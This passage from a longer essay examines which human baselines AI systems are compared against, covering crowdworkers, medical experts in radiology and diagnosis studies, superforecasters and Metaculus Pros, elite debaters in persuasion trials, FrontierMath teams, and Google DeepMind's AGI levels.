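The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, comes much closer to measuring the average adult. It tests representative samples of people aged 16 to 65 in participating countries on reading, arithmetic and problem solving. It places questions and people on the same scale, divided into levels, so readers can see which questions adults at each level usually get right. The OECD has asked computer scientists which of the questions AI could answer. Their judgments allow AI to be compared with adults at each level, but they are experts' opinions rather than a model's own answers.

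Crowdworker baselines miss the adults at the survey's lowest levels. These adults can understand only short, simple texts and would struggle with many of the passages in SQuAD or SuperGLUE. Few of them are likely to look for work labelling text online, and fewer still would pass a qualifying test.

### When a cheap sample is enough

The choice of people hardly matters on tasks that almost anyone can do, as with the benchmark modelled on children's intelligence tests. SuperGLUE's crowdworkers scored 100% on two of its tests, one about the likely cause or effect of an event and one about whom a pronoun refers to, so no other group could have done better. Similarly, if crowdworkers score 97% on a test, even the best people can score only three points higher.

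A convenience sample is also good enough when it beats the model by a wide margin. On one of GLUE's tests, made up of common-sense puzzles about pronouns, Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers got 95.9% after 20 practice examples, while the best models got 65.1%. Better training or closer attention would only have widened the gap, so the researchers could safely say that people were ahead.

The reverse conclusion, that a model that beats crowdworkers also beats the average adult, is much less safe. The crowdworkers may have been rushing, or may never have seen the labelling rules before. On the other hand, qualifying tests can push a crowdworker baseline above what the average adult would score. Without a separate measurement of ordinary adults, nobody can tell which of these errors is larger, so a narrow win over crowdworkers is weak evidence about the average adult.

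### Who judged the translations?

People also judge AI systems' work, and their skill can change the result. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators and better than crowdworkers. The judges were bilingual crowdworkers, who saw one sentence at a time with a translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The Microsoft team defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations.

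Under this definition, bad judges make parity easier to reach. If every judge moved the slider at random, the human and machine translations would get about the same average rating, and the machine would probably reach parity however bad its translations were. The team included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers, but noticing a damaged sentence takes less skill than telling a good translation from a slightly better one.

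Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had five other people judge the same translations. Two were professional translators, and three were bilingual researchers in language technology with no translation qualifications. They ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence.

On sentences that were originally Chinese, the professionals ranked the human translations significantly higher than Microsoft's, by 2.2 to 1.2 on Toral and colleagues' scale. The researchers also ranked the human translations higher, but the difference, 1.3 to 0.9, was not significant. By Microsoft's definition, its system had therefore reached human parity according to the researchers but not according to the professionals. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (0.25 against 0.13, where 1 is complete agreement).

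Five judges are too few to show how much expertise matters, and none was a crowdworker. But Toral and colleagues cite earlier work across 11 languages in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professionals did, which also suggests that expertise matters.

The original test had other problems that better judges could not have fixed. About half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, which seems to make them easier for a machine to translate. On that half, the five judges ranked Microsoft's system slightly above the human translators, though the difference was not statistically significant. The crowdworkers also saw each sentence in isolation, so they could easily miss a mistake such as a pronoun that referred to the wrong person. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) found that people preferred the human translations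 more strongly when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences.

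## Who counts as an expert, and how much do experts differ?

Someone may count as an expert because they have a credential, such as a medical licence, decades of practice, a specialism in exactly the task on the test, or a record of getting the answer right. These are often different people, so the choice of criterion can change the standard considerably. Medicine is a good example because doctors have well-defined exams, ranks and specialties, and several studies have compared them with AI.

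### Four ways to be an expert

A credential is the easiest sign of expertise to check, but it is a fairly low bar, because the weakest person to pass an exam gets the same certificate as the strongest. In 2026 Harrison.ai, which makes AI models for radiology, announced that its model Harrison.Rad 1.5 had passed the FRCR 2B Short Case, one of the exams that UK radiologists take to qualify. According to Axis Imaging News, no other AI model in the company's evaluation passed. If passing such an exam is enough to count as an expert, Harrison.Rad 1.5 is already an expert radiologist.

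Passing a medical exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. An exam can cover only a small part of medicine, and it works because a candidate who knows that part usually knows much of the rest. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. The study used 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, and the best model score was 94.8%. If the models were like stronger human candidates, they should have failed mostly on questions that people also failed. A simulation of that case gave a correlation of 0.63 between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. The actual correlation was 0.40, and García-Hidalgo cautions against treating the models'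 scores as equivalent evidence of human competence.

Experts with more years of practice are usually harder to outperform, but choosing them for the comparison doesn't always change whether the AI does better. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1-preview with doctors on 20 teaching cases. o1-preview got full marks for its written reasoning 98% of the time, compared with 35% for attending physicians, who have finished training, and 22% for residents, who are still training in a specialty. But o1-preview was not significantly better than either group at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

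Specialists set a higher standard for AI in their own field than outside it. A dermatologist with 30 years of practice may be a poor judge of a brain scan. GPQA's non-experts were also highly educated, but in subjects other than the ones they were tested on.

Of the four criteria, only demonstrated accuracy measures the ability itself. The 15 web-design experts who did no better than chance in Dooskin's test may well have had experience and good job titles. But top scorers tend to be partly lucky, so researchers should pick accurate people using one set of cases and measure them on another.

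### A model between trainees and specialists

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four board-certified radiologists, four radiology trainees and five AI models on 50 difficult cases, each an X-ray, CT or MRI image without any patient history. Each case asked for the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%.

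Three months later Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the team ran it on the same cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that a general-purpose model had outperformed trainees for the first time.

| Who read the 50 cases | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
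| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs through Google's programming interface | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, one run on the web | November 2025 | 51% |
| Four radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

The trainees' overall score of 45% doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Datta and colleagues also report scores by type of image, and the trainees got 57% on the 24 CT scans, 58% on the 13 MRI scans and 53% on the 13 X-rays. All three scores are above 45%, and their average, weighted by number of images, is 56%. The same calculation for GPT-5, which scored 22%, 45% and 31%, gives 30%, matching its overall score. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If 56% is the right figure for the trainees, Gemini 3.0 Pro was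 about level with them rather than clearly ahead.

Even if 45% is correct, it is the average of only four trainees. If trainees' scores have a standard deviation of ten points, an average of four would typically be off by about five, so the six-point lead of Gemini's web score over theirs could be due to chance. The radiologists' lead of 26 points or more is much less likely to be.

The size of that lead partly reflects the choice of cases. To separate novices from experts, the team chose hard cases with a single clear answer visible in the image. On routine X-rays, the trainees would presumably have been closer to the radiologists, and perhaps the models would have been too. Datta and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on exam-style radiology cases, which was not statistically different from the score of expert radiologists.

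The team has since built a second version with 200 cases, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Readers now state how confident they are and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists got 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, so most of the experts' remaining advantage seems to lie in knowing when they might be wrong. This matters in a hospital, where a doctor can ask for another scan, but a test that counts only correct answers would not measure it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the gap may have narrowed further.

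### Twenty-one generalists against MAI-DxO

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found a very large gap in the other direction. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. One language model looks up the findings in the case file, and another scores the diagnosis.

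Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, prompts one language model to act as five doctors with different jobs, such as ranking the possible diagnoses or arguing against the most likely one. Its most accurate version, which combines the answers of several such panels, diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, averaged 19.9%. They had a median of 12 years' experience, worked alone, took about 12 minutes per case, and could not use search engines, AI or other outside sources.

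The doctors differed a great deal. The best scored 41%, twice the average, though some of that gap was probably luck. Doctors completed an average of 36 cases each, and if all 21 had a true accuracy of 20%, the luckiest would still score about 33%.

Two apparently unfair features of the comparison matter little. First, MAI-DxO was scored on all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Second, MAI-DxO's 85.5% is a pooled score and the doctors' average is not, but OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without any panel, and the older GPT-4o scored 49.3%, more than the best doctor.

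A more serious objection is that doctors do not work like this. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that these doctors were all generalists and had no access to specialists, colleagues or textbooks. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer sends the patient to an oncologist, and few would try to finish the diagnosis alone in 12 minutes.

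Nori and colleagues concede much of this, and call their human result a first approximation. They barred search engines because a doctor could have found the published answers to the cases online, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. They chose generalists because the cases range across all of medicine, which they argue nobody could expect one doctor to master. They also ask, without answering, whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

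This is a good reason to block search engines, but not to deny doctors a printed textbook, which would not contain the answer to a case published last year. The reply also doesn't support Microsoft's public claims. The company announced the result under the title *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, and Fortune (2025) quoted its claim that the system's clinical reasoning exceeds, in many respects, that of "any individual physician". No specialist took the test. An oncologist might have done much better on the cancer cases, although someone would first have had to identify them as cancer cases.

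The study supports a narrower claim, that MAI-DxO solves puzzling cases far more often than a generalist without help. This could matter to a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialists nearby. It would matter less for ordinary illness, since none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

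### Two internists and 76 emergency patients

The emergency-room experiment that Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026 is probably the year's strongest comparison of AI with physicians, because it used real patients and blind grading. The team used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a large Boston hospital. For each patient, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians read the notes available at three stages and listed the most likely diagnoses. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

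| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures are the share of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. o1's lead was statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission. At admission, o1 was right for 62 patients, Physician 1 for 60 and Physician 2 for 53. The two doctors therefore differed more from each other at that stage than the better one did from o1, and two doctors are too few to show which is more typical.

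Both doctors were board-certified in internal medicine, according to an earlier version of the study, but several headlines said that AI had beaten emergency doctors. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objected that the study had not tested any emergency doctors, and TechCrunch changed its headline after the criticism. The doctors' specialty may also have affected the result. Internists typically look after patients once they are admitted, and they nearly matched o1 at the stage closest to that work. That stage also had the most information, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

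The "hundreds of physicians" in the same article come from its other experiments. Arjun Manrai, one of its senior authors, told Michigan Public that the model had outperformed "our very large physician baseline". The largest group, of 553 people, estimated the probability of disease in five cases. It included 290 residents, 202 attending physicians, and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so fewer than two in five had finished training as doctors. None of the 553 took part in the emergency-room comparison.

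On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview's median score was 89%, while doctors using ordinary resources had a median of 34%. A letter by allenlimd, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, disputes that this 55-point gap shows the model is better than physicians. Caution seems right, because a marking scheme that awards points for each correct item can favour whoever writes the longest list.

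The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The version in *Science* made a more modest claim, although the emergency-room results had hardly changed. Its title begins with "Performance", and its abstract says that the model outperformed "physician baselines".

### Are experts the fair standard, or is the word too elastic?

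People who favour experts as the standard argue that experts do the task in real life, so they are the ones a model would assist or replace. This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer comparisons than it seems to. At triage, for example, a nurse decides how soon a patient needs to see a doctor. Producing a list of diagnoses from the nurse's notes is not quite anyone's job. Brodeur and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that emergency decisions often centre on triage and immediate management. Radiologists do read images for a living, but they usually have the patient's history as well. The generalists in Microsoft's study see patients every day, but they would refer most of the patients in the test to someone else.

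The argument supports comparing AI with people who do this particular task, using the tools they normally have. A credential doesn't guarantee that someone does the task or has those tools.

Sceptics argue that "expert" can be defined loosely enough to support whatever verdict a writer wants. RadLE gives them some support, because the radiology trainees whom Gemini 3.0 Pro outperformed are qualified doctors. A press release could have said that the model outperformed doctors at reading scans, while a hospital could have used the same table to say that it was far below expert level.

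The choice among the experts tested affects the result only when the model's score falls within the range of their scores, as Gemini's did on RadLE. Even then, readers can usually interpret the result if they know who the experts were. MAI-DxO scored more than twice as high as the best of 21 generalists, so it beats them whether the standard is the average doctor, the most experienced or the most accurate. That result could be reversed only by testing different doctors or by letting these ones use books and consult colleagues.

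### What to report about the experts

The STREAM reporting standard already asks for the number of experts, but readers also need to know each expert's score. An average of 20% could mean that every expert scored 20%, or that a few scored very high and most scored very low. A model at 40% would beat every expert in the first case but lose to the best ones in the second. Brodeur and colleagues give both doctors' scores, and Nori and colleagues give the average and the best score. Datta and colleagues give only group averages, so readers can't tell whether the best trainee beat Gemini or the worst radiologist lost to it.

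A study that compares AI with experts should report their career stage and specialty along with their qualifications, and say whether the specialty matches the task. "Physician" can mean a first-year resident or a professor of neurology, and virologists and machine-learning researchers have narrow specialties too. Knowing how the researchers found their experts also helps, since volunteers who enjoy hard cases may be better than their colleagues.

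Finally, a report should state how long the experts had and what they could use, including whether they could look things up, ask a colleague or see the patient. The RadLE paper does not mention whether its radiologists could consult anything. Details about the experts take little space, as in "o1 did better than two board-certified internists who read the records of 76 emergency patients."

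## Should the standard be the best humans, alone or in teams?

The best of the 21 doctors in Microsoft's diagnosis study scored 41%. If Microsoft had tested 210 doctors, the top score would probably have been higher, even if the extra doctors had been no better on average. The top score tends to rise with the number of people tested, so "better than the best human" means little without that number.

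The best human score depends on how many people are tested. The best of 100 people has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of scoring above the 99th percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 people scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. On a test with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, those are scores of 75, 85 and 92, so a model that scores 80 would typically beat the best of 10 people but not the best of 100. The best of a million people would average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is one reason beating a world chess champion is more impressive than beating the best of a few dozen volunteers.

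Top scores also partly reflect luck. If luck accounts for half the variance on this test, the best of 100 people would score about 85 the first time but about 73 on an equivalent second test. A model with a true level of 80 would score below that person's first result and above the second. The main forecasting and persuasion contests reduce this problem by choosing their top performers from earlier results.

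### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

Top forecasters are easier to identify than top performers in most fields, because anyone can check a prediction once the outcome is known. Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The usual measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

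ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about the probabilities of future events, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Half of its questions come from data series, such as inflation expectations or counts of riots. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and include one on whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030.

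Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported in October 2025 that the general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year as models overtook it. Superforecasters still led with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 (lower is better), against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. GPT-4.5 therefore forecast better than the public but worse than superforecasters. The trend suggested that models would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026.

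AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Institute could not statistically distinguish the superforecasters from systems submitted by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models, the p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The other systems' p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. As with Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

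*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not taken part since. Models released later answered different questions, so they can only be compared with the superforecasters through older models that share questions with both. Each step adds error that could favour either side, so this objection makes parity less certain but doesn't show that people are still ahead.

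Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. ForecastBench takes the median of their separate forecasts, which is probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster's own forecast. Taking the median can cancel out individual errors, but if one forecaster spots a crucial fact, the others don't hear about it. A system that ties with the median is therefore probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster working alone, but it has not been compared with a team of superforecasters working together.

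Good Judgment's complaint about the questions limits what can be concluded from parity. Some of the market questions were about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases and climate records help a great deal with such questions, but the company says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations where data are scarce.

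A different problem is that AI systems can score well by copying market prices. On the leaderboard that allows tools and other help, each market question comes with a recent market forecast, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and were identical on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line*, a forum post about ForecastBench, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would have ranked in the top sixth. Good Judgment doesn't show that the leading systems of 2026 copy prices, only that the Institute has not ruled it out. The objection also doesn't apply to the questions from data series, which have no market price to copy. AI systems matched the superforecasters on those in May 2026.

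If superforecasters could reliably beat prediction markets, an AI system that copied a market's forecasts would fall short of the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. On the day before the election, their forecasts for 16 races had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). These scores assumed that the Democrat would win in Alaska, where counting continued. But roughly four fifths of the lead came from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the superforecasters had given the winning Democrat a better chance than the market had. Races on the same night tend to swing together, so the advantage in those states may reflect little more than one good judgment about the national mood. The comparison did not include an AI system.

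The Institute planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. A new round would replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment argues that it will not fix much else unless the forecasters can work as they usually do.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus avoid several of these problems. Metaculus chooses professional forecasters, or Pros, for their record on the site, and has ten of them answer some of the same questions as AI bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which the Pros had three days for each of 99 questions. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using separate questions, so a bot could not get onto the team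 through luck on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median.

For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is 100 × ln(b / p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pro team gave it. If the Pros gave the right answer 70% and the bots gave it 57%, the bots would score about −20. The table translates each tournament's average score in this way.

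| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros | Bots' probability if the Pros gave the right answer 70% | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | no |

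*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in more than nine tournaments out of ten. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' wins "by a large margin" as a sign that people were still ahead. That margin had nearly disappeared by the spring tournament, but Metaculus didn't publish that analysis until September.

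The Pros still look better when ranked as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. But their spring forecasts were not really solo efforts, because each Pro could read the others' forecasts and comments before answering, while the bots had no such discussion. The margins of error were also wide. The best Pro in spring averaged 25.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9 to 31.7, and the best bot averaged 20.5, with an interval from 14.4 to 26.5. Metaculus warns that the more individuals it ranks, the more likely it is that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

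Pooling forecasts helped the bots only when the team was small. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because most of its members were weaker forecasters than the top ten. Adding many weaker forecasters to the Pro team would presumably lower its score too. Whether AI has matched a team of forecasters therefore depends on who was on the team.

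The Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone, shows how much casual participants can affect a ranking. In the Spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. Everyone who beat it was among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so it also ranked 33rd in that group, in the lower half. Most of the other people had not answered enough questions to rank high.

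That bot was far from the best available. An AI system entered by Preseen, a forecasting firm, came third in the same Cup, and by 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports both results. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls them more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, although he thinks researchers still have to test it on others, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. When the humans are Metaculus Pros who can confer, there is better evidence that AI equals them than that it beats them.

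### Champion debaters against a fast writer

In persuasion, AI's lead is much clearer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and several groups of people try to change the minds of British adults in text chats. Before and after each chat, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

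| Who did the persuading | Number | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | about 13 practice chats | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice chats | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
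| AI | six models | a prompt to provide information | about 13 |

The researchers tried hard to recruit good human persuaders and motivate them to do well. They invited roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people from a four-round tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose which issues everyone would argue about. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each chat, based on how they did relative to the AI.

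The highest of the 318 individual estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 points below the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated these estimates by pulling extreme results towards the group average, to allow for luck. They also estimated the chance that a new member of each group would beat the AI. It was highest for the tournament winners, at 0.09%, so they would have to test about 1,100 more tournament winners to expect one who beat it. This figure assumes that persuasive skill follows a bell curve even at the extreme, where there is little data, so it gives only a rough idea of how rare such a person would be.

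For coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their own chats had shifted someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point over their earlier results was not statistically significant.

The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write at about the same length and speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached group fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 points either way.

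The slowed AI still had some advantages over the coached debaters. Its chats lasted 6.4 turns on average, against their 4.7, so it wrote roughly 350 words per conversation to their 280. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims, compared with their around five. Since the results were level, the debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim. Across all the groups and models, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

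Whether AI is a better persuader than the best humans or only a faster one depends on what is being claimed. If the claim is about skill at choosing arguments, the slowed AI is the fairer comparison, and the result is a tie. But the full-speed AI is the right comparison for claims about effects on voters or donors, because campaigns have no reason to slow their chatbots down.

The rules may have slowed people more than real life would, since nobody could paste text or start typing while waiting for a reply. In a real campaign, a debater might have prepared paragraphs ready to send. Five or six debaters writing different parts of a reply at once could also produce about 294 words in the time one of them takes to write 54, though that would still take a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only individuals, so it is unknown how much of the gap a team would close.

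The canvassers' result is harder to interpret. They had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did slightly worse than laypeople who had won an online tournament. Much of a canvasser's skill may lie in face-to-face conversation, which a text chat doesn't use. The experiment shows that AI beats canvassers at persuading people by text, but not whether it would beat them in person.

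In a further experiment, the researchers tested fundraising, the canvassers' own job. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the chat, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per participant than the control group, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised 21.3 pence more. This is more convincing than a change in stated opinion because participants gave up real money, though only a little.

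Most of these effects faded. When 2,782 participants rated the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the people's from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over people had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

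### What one team solves and what all teams solve between them

When the standard is human teams, researchers can use either the average team's score or the combined score of all the teams. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, while the teams combined solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. A model that solved 25% in one attempt would beat the average team but not the teams combined.

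The higher figure does not show the most that mathematicians could score. Most teams were a roughly even mix of undergraduates and people with graduate training, drawn largely from the Boston area, where few specialise in mathematical analysis. The figure is also not the score that one large team would have got. It counts every problem that any team solved, as ImageNet's "optimistic" human did for photographs, and assumes that someone could tell which team's answer was right. A large team might have solved more problems by dividing them up, or fewer by rejecting correct answers after discussion.

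The two figures also suggest that the teams tended to solve the same problems. If each team had solved a random 19% of the problems, just three teams together would have solved about 47% (1 − 0.81³).

Models can likewise be scored on one run or on the best of many. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports running GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times to see which problems it could solve at least once. Some evidence suggests that the share of problems solved at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs, so going from 10 runs to 100 would add about as much as going from one to 10. A model's best-of-many score therefore depends on the number of attempts, much as the best human's score depends on the number of people.

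If a system makes many attempts, the fair human comparison depends on how it chooses its final answer. In some mathematics, a computer can check every proof and discard the wrong ones, so one success in 32 attempts is enough. The matching human standard is what at least one of several people or teams can solve. In medical diagnosis, there is usually no immediate way to pick the right answer out of 32, so counting a case as solved because one attempt was correct would exaggerate what the system can do for a patient. A system that chooses its answer by a vote among its attempts should be compared with a group of people who vote.

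An AI system whose parts exchange information should be compared with a team of people who can talk to each other. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of five doctors, so Microsoft would need to test it against a group of real doctors with different specialties who can confer before claiming that it diagnoses better than doctors can.

Comparing AI and humans on equal budgets makes sense when the claim is about value for money. Thirty-two AI attempts may cost less than an hour of one expert's time, and a buyer cares more about the price of an answer than the number of attempts behind it. The objection that this standard is too hard on AI is therefore reasonable for claims about value. It doesn't justify a claim about ability, because the lone expert might also have improved with 31 more attempts or a few colleagues.

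One person is still the fair comparison when people do the work alone, as in an exam or most chats with a canvasser. Donors rarely meet a team of canvassers, so AI shouldn't have to beat a team to count as matching canvassers. For forecasts that inform a government or a large company, a team is a realistic alternative to AI. There, the ten Pros who could read one another's reasoning are a better standard than any one of them, and better than the median of superforecasters who never spoke to one another.

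## Which humans do definitions and scales of AI ability name?

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe the people a system has to match, often before anyone has taken a test, whereas benchmark makers usually write a test first and then look for people to take it. The people described in these definitions range from an unskilled adult to everyone alive.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

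Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind give one of the most detailed lists in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They rate AI systems by how well the systems do a task and how many kinds of task they can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. To earn a level as a general AI, a system must reach it on most non-physical tasks. In September 2023 the team judged ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall.

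The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in the language. This raises the bar, and raises it most for rare skills. Suppose that a share s of adults have a skill, and that all of them do the task better than everyone else. A system that beats a share q of the skilled then beats 1 − s × (1 − q) of all adults:

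| Level | Skilled adults beaten | All adults beaten, if 90% have the skill | If 10% have it | If 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50% | 55% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Expert | 90% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Exceptional | 99% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

If the percentiles weren't restricted to skilled adults, the 50th percentile at reading X-rays would describe an ordinary adult who is guessing. Because of the restriction, a program that reads X-rays better than 99% of adults but worse than every radiologist is rated only Emerging.

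Morris and colleagues did not always follow their own rule of comparing AI with skilled people, which requires deciding who counts as skilled. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than "most people are able to draw". That compares the program with adults in general, most of whom can't draw well. Professional illustrators would have been much harder to beat, since DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

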